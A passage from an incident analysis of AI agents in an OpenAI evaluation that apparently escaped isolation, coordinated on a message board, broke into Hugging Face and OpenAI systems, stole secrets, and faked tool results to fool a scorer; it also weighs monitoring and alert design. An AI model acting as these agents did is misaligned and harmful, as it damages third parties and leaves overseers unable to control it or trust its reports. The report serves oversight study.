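For the same reason, stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, and the break-in began six days later. To prevent it, staff would have had to recognise that the model's behaviour was the problem and keep the model out of similar evaluations until they had dealt with that behaviour.

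### 8 to 20 July: from the break-in to the shutdown

OpenAI reports no alert during the break-in. Shortly beforehand, on 9 July, its network controls had blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A blocked connection is a useful warning because it shows what an agent is trying to do, but OpenAI does not say whether this one produced an alert.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In hindsight, OpenAI missed a connection, but this one was much harder to make than those in May and June because OpenAI had recently patched the escape routes it knew about, and an outside attacker was a natural explanation.

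The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They kept going while staff investigated:

- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59, they took control of the machine that hosted part of Artifactory.
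- At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34, an agent solved the task it had been set.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the evaluations.

The first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. An agent that acted every five seconds would take about 4,000 actions in that time. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay came from waiting, investigating, getting approval or finding the runs, so it is hard to tell which part most needed fixing.

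The missed activity also made the later attack easier. In one run on 19 July, agents regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory.

On 20 July the two companies connected their investigations through matching credentials and server names, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later they found and shut down another version with little traffic, so even during a company-wide response OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it needed to stop.

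### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

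No agent tried to tell a human, and a search of the agents' transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. An obvious reporting channel might have helped those that saw no way to report, but most agents were trying to help the others cheat, so an organisation could not rely on such reports.

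It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI ended the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The investigators also found that some of the telemetry was false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the result of a tool call to make it appear to an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the examples they found were small and obvious, and the steps needed to set up the deception remained visible.

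This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The graders and monitors may have used a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. If they used the same transcripts, a monitor would sometimes have read a false account of what an agent had done. A host log could reveal the mismatch, unless the agent had altered that log too.

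The investigation team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to examine. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the independent report confirms much of what the agents did, but not what overseers saw or why they made their decisions.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts it had selected, which contained about 30% of the relevant agent activity. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied a larger set that covered just over 90% of the activity on the message board. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted.

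In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they also worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits for their analysis for free.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators caught several of the model's errors and expect that others remain. An early search for deception missed all of the falsified tool results. The team came across them in follow-up work and then designed a search for transcript tampering, which found many more.

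### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring of model reasoning had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On timing alone, this is plausible. Agents started the new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to them about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert sent a day and a half after the board started would still have met the claim.

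It would also have had many chances. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. Suppose a monitor recognised the problem in only 10% of sessions and its misses were independent. With 50 agents, the chance of at least one alert would be

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Real misses would not be independent, because most of the agents were copies of one model and behaved similarly. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made them easier to catch than agents that hid their plans.

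OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, which weakens it. The company says it improved its detection of these behaviours "with the benefit of hindsight", and a monitor adjusted to find a known kind of misconduct will usually find it. The investigators' experience with falsified tool results shows how different an unfamiliar kind of misconduct can be. A better test would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen.

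OpenAI also doesn't give the monitor's false positive rate. Suppose an evaluation has 20,000 agents, 1,200 of which join a message board, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would flag 1,080 of the agents on the board and 188 others, so about 85% of its alerts would be correct. But in an evaluation with 20,000 agents and no misconduct, it would raise 200 alerts, all false. If each one paged the security team, staff would soon have good reason to distrust the alerts.

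Paging people only for severe alerts would mean fewer pages, but the monitor would then have to rank severity correctly. OpenAI found that its models often cheated during training, mostly in minor ways such as looking up answers on public websites. A monitor could detect the message board and still classify it as another minor case of cheating.

Even a timely page would not have been enough unless staff had also decided differently. On 27 June responders had a correct alert and knew about the message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly by making pausing the default for severe alerts. The port sweep was real, so staff would have had to pause the evaluation if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI is also developing escalation rules for unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make it harder to dismiss a message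 board as harmless.

No outsider has verified the detection claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI could let an independent team run the monitor on the July sessions mixed with ordinary research sessions, with the alert threshold fixed in advance. The team could report when the monitor would first have paged someone about the July sessions and how many false pages would have come before that.

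### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. She also criticises OpenAI's report for omitting the prompt that researchers gave the agents. The independent investigation partly supplies this information. It found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified software flaw, so a vague prompt is unlikely to explain the attack.

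OpenAI's history includes only the signals that turned out to matter. It omits how many other alerts staff were handling, which is a more serious omission for judging oversight. Letting the evaluation continue looks careless if the port sweep was one of three alerts that week. But if there were 300, the on-call staff may have been overloaded, and OpenAI would need fewer false alarms or more reviewers as well as better judgement. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals, and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

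Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. These investigations may uncover internal messages from 27 June, which could show what the on-call staff knew and why they let the evaluation run.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check claims about the agents, but the traces alone would not explain the decisions of the people overseeing the agents. Explaining those decisions would require a record of each alert, who saw it, what they concluded and who else they told.

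Existing European rules may not require a report on an incident like this. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
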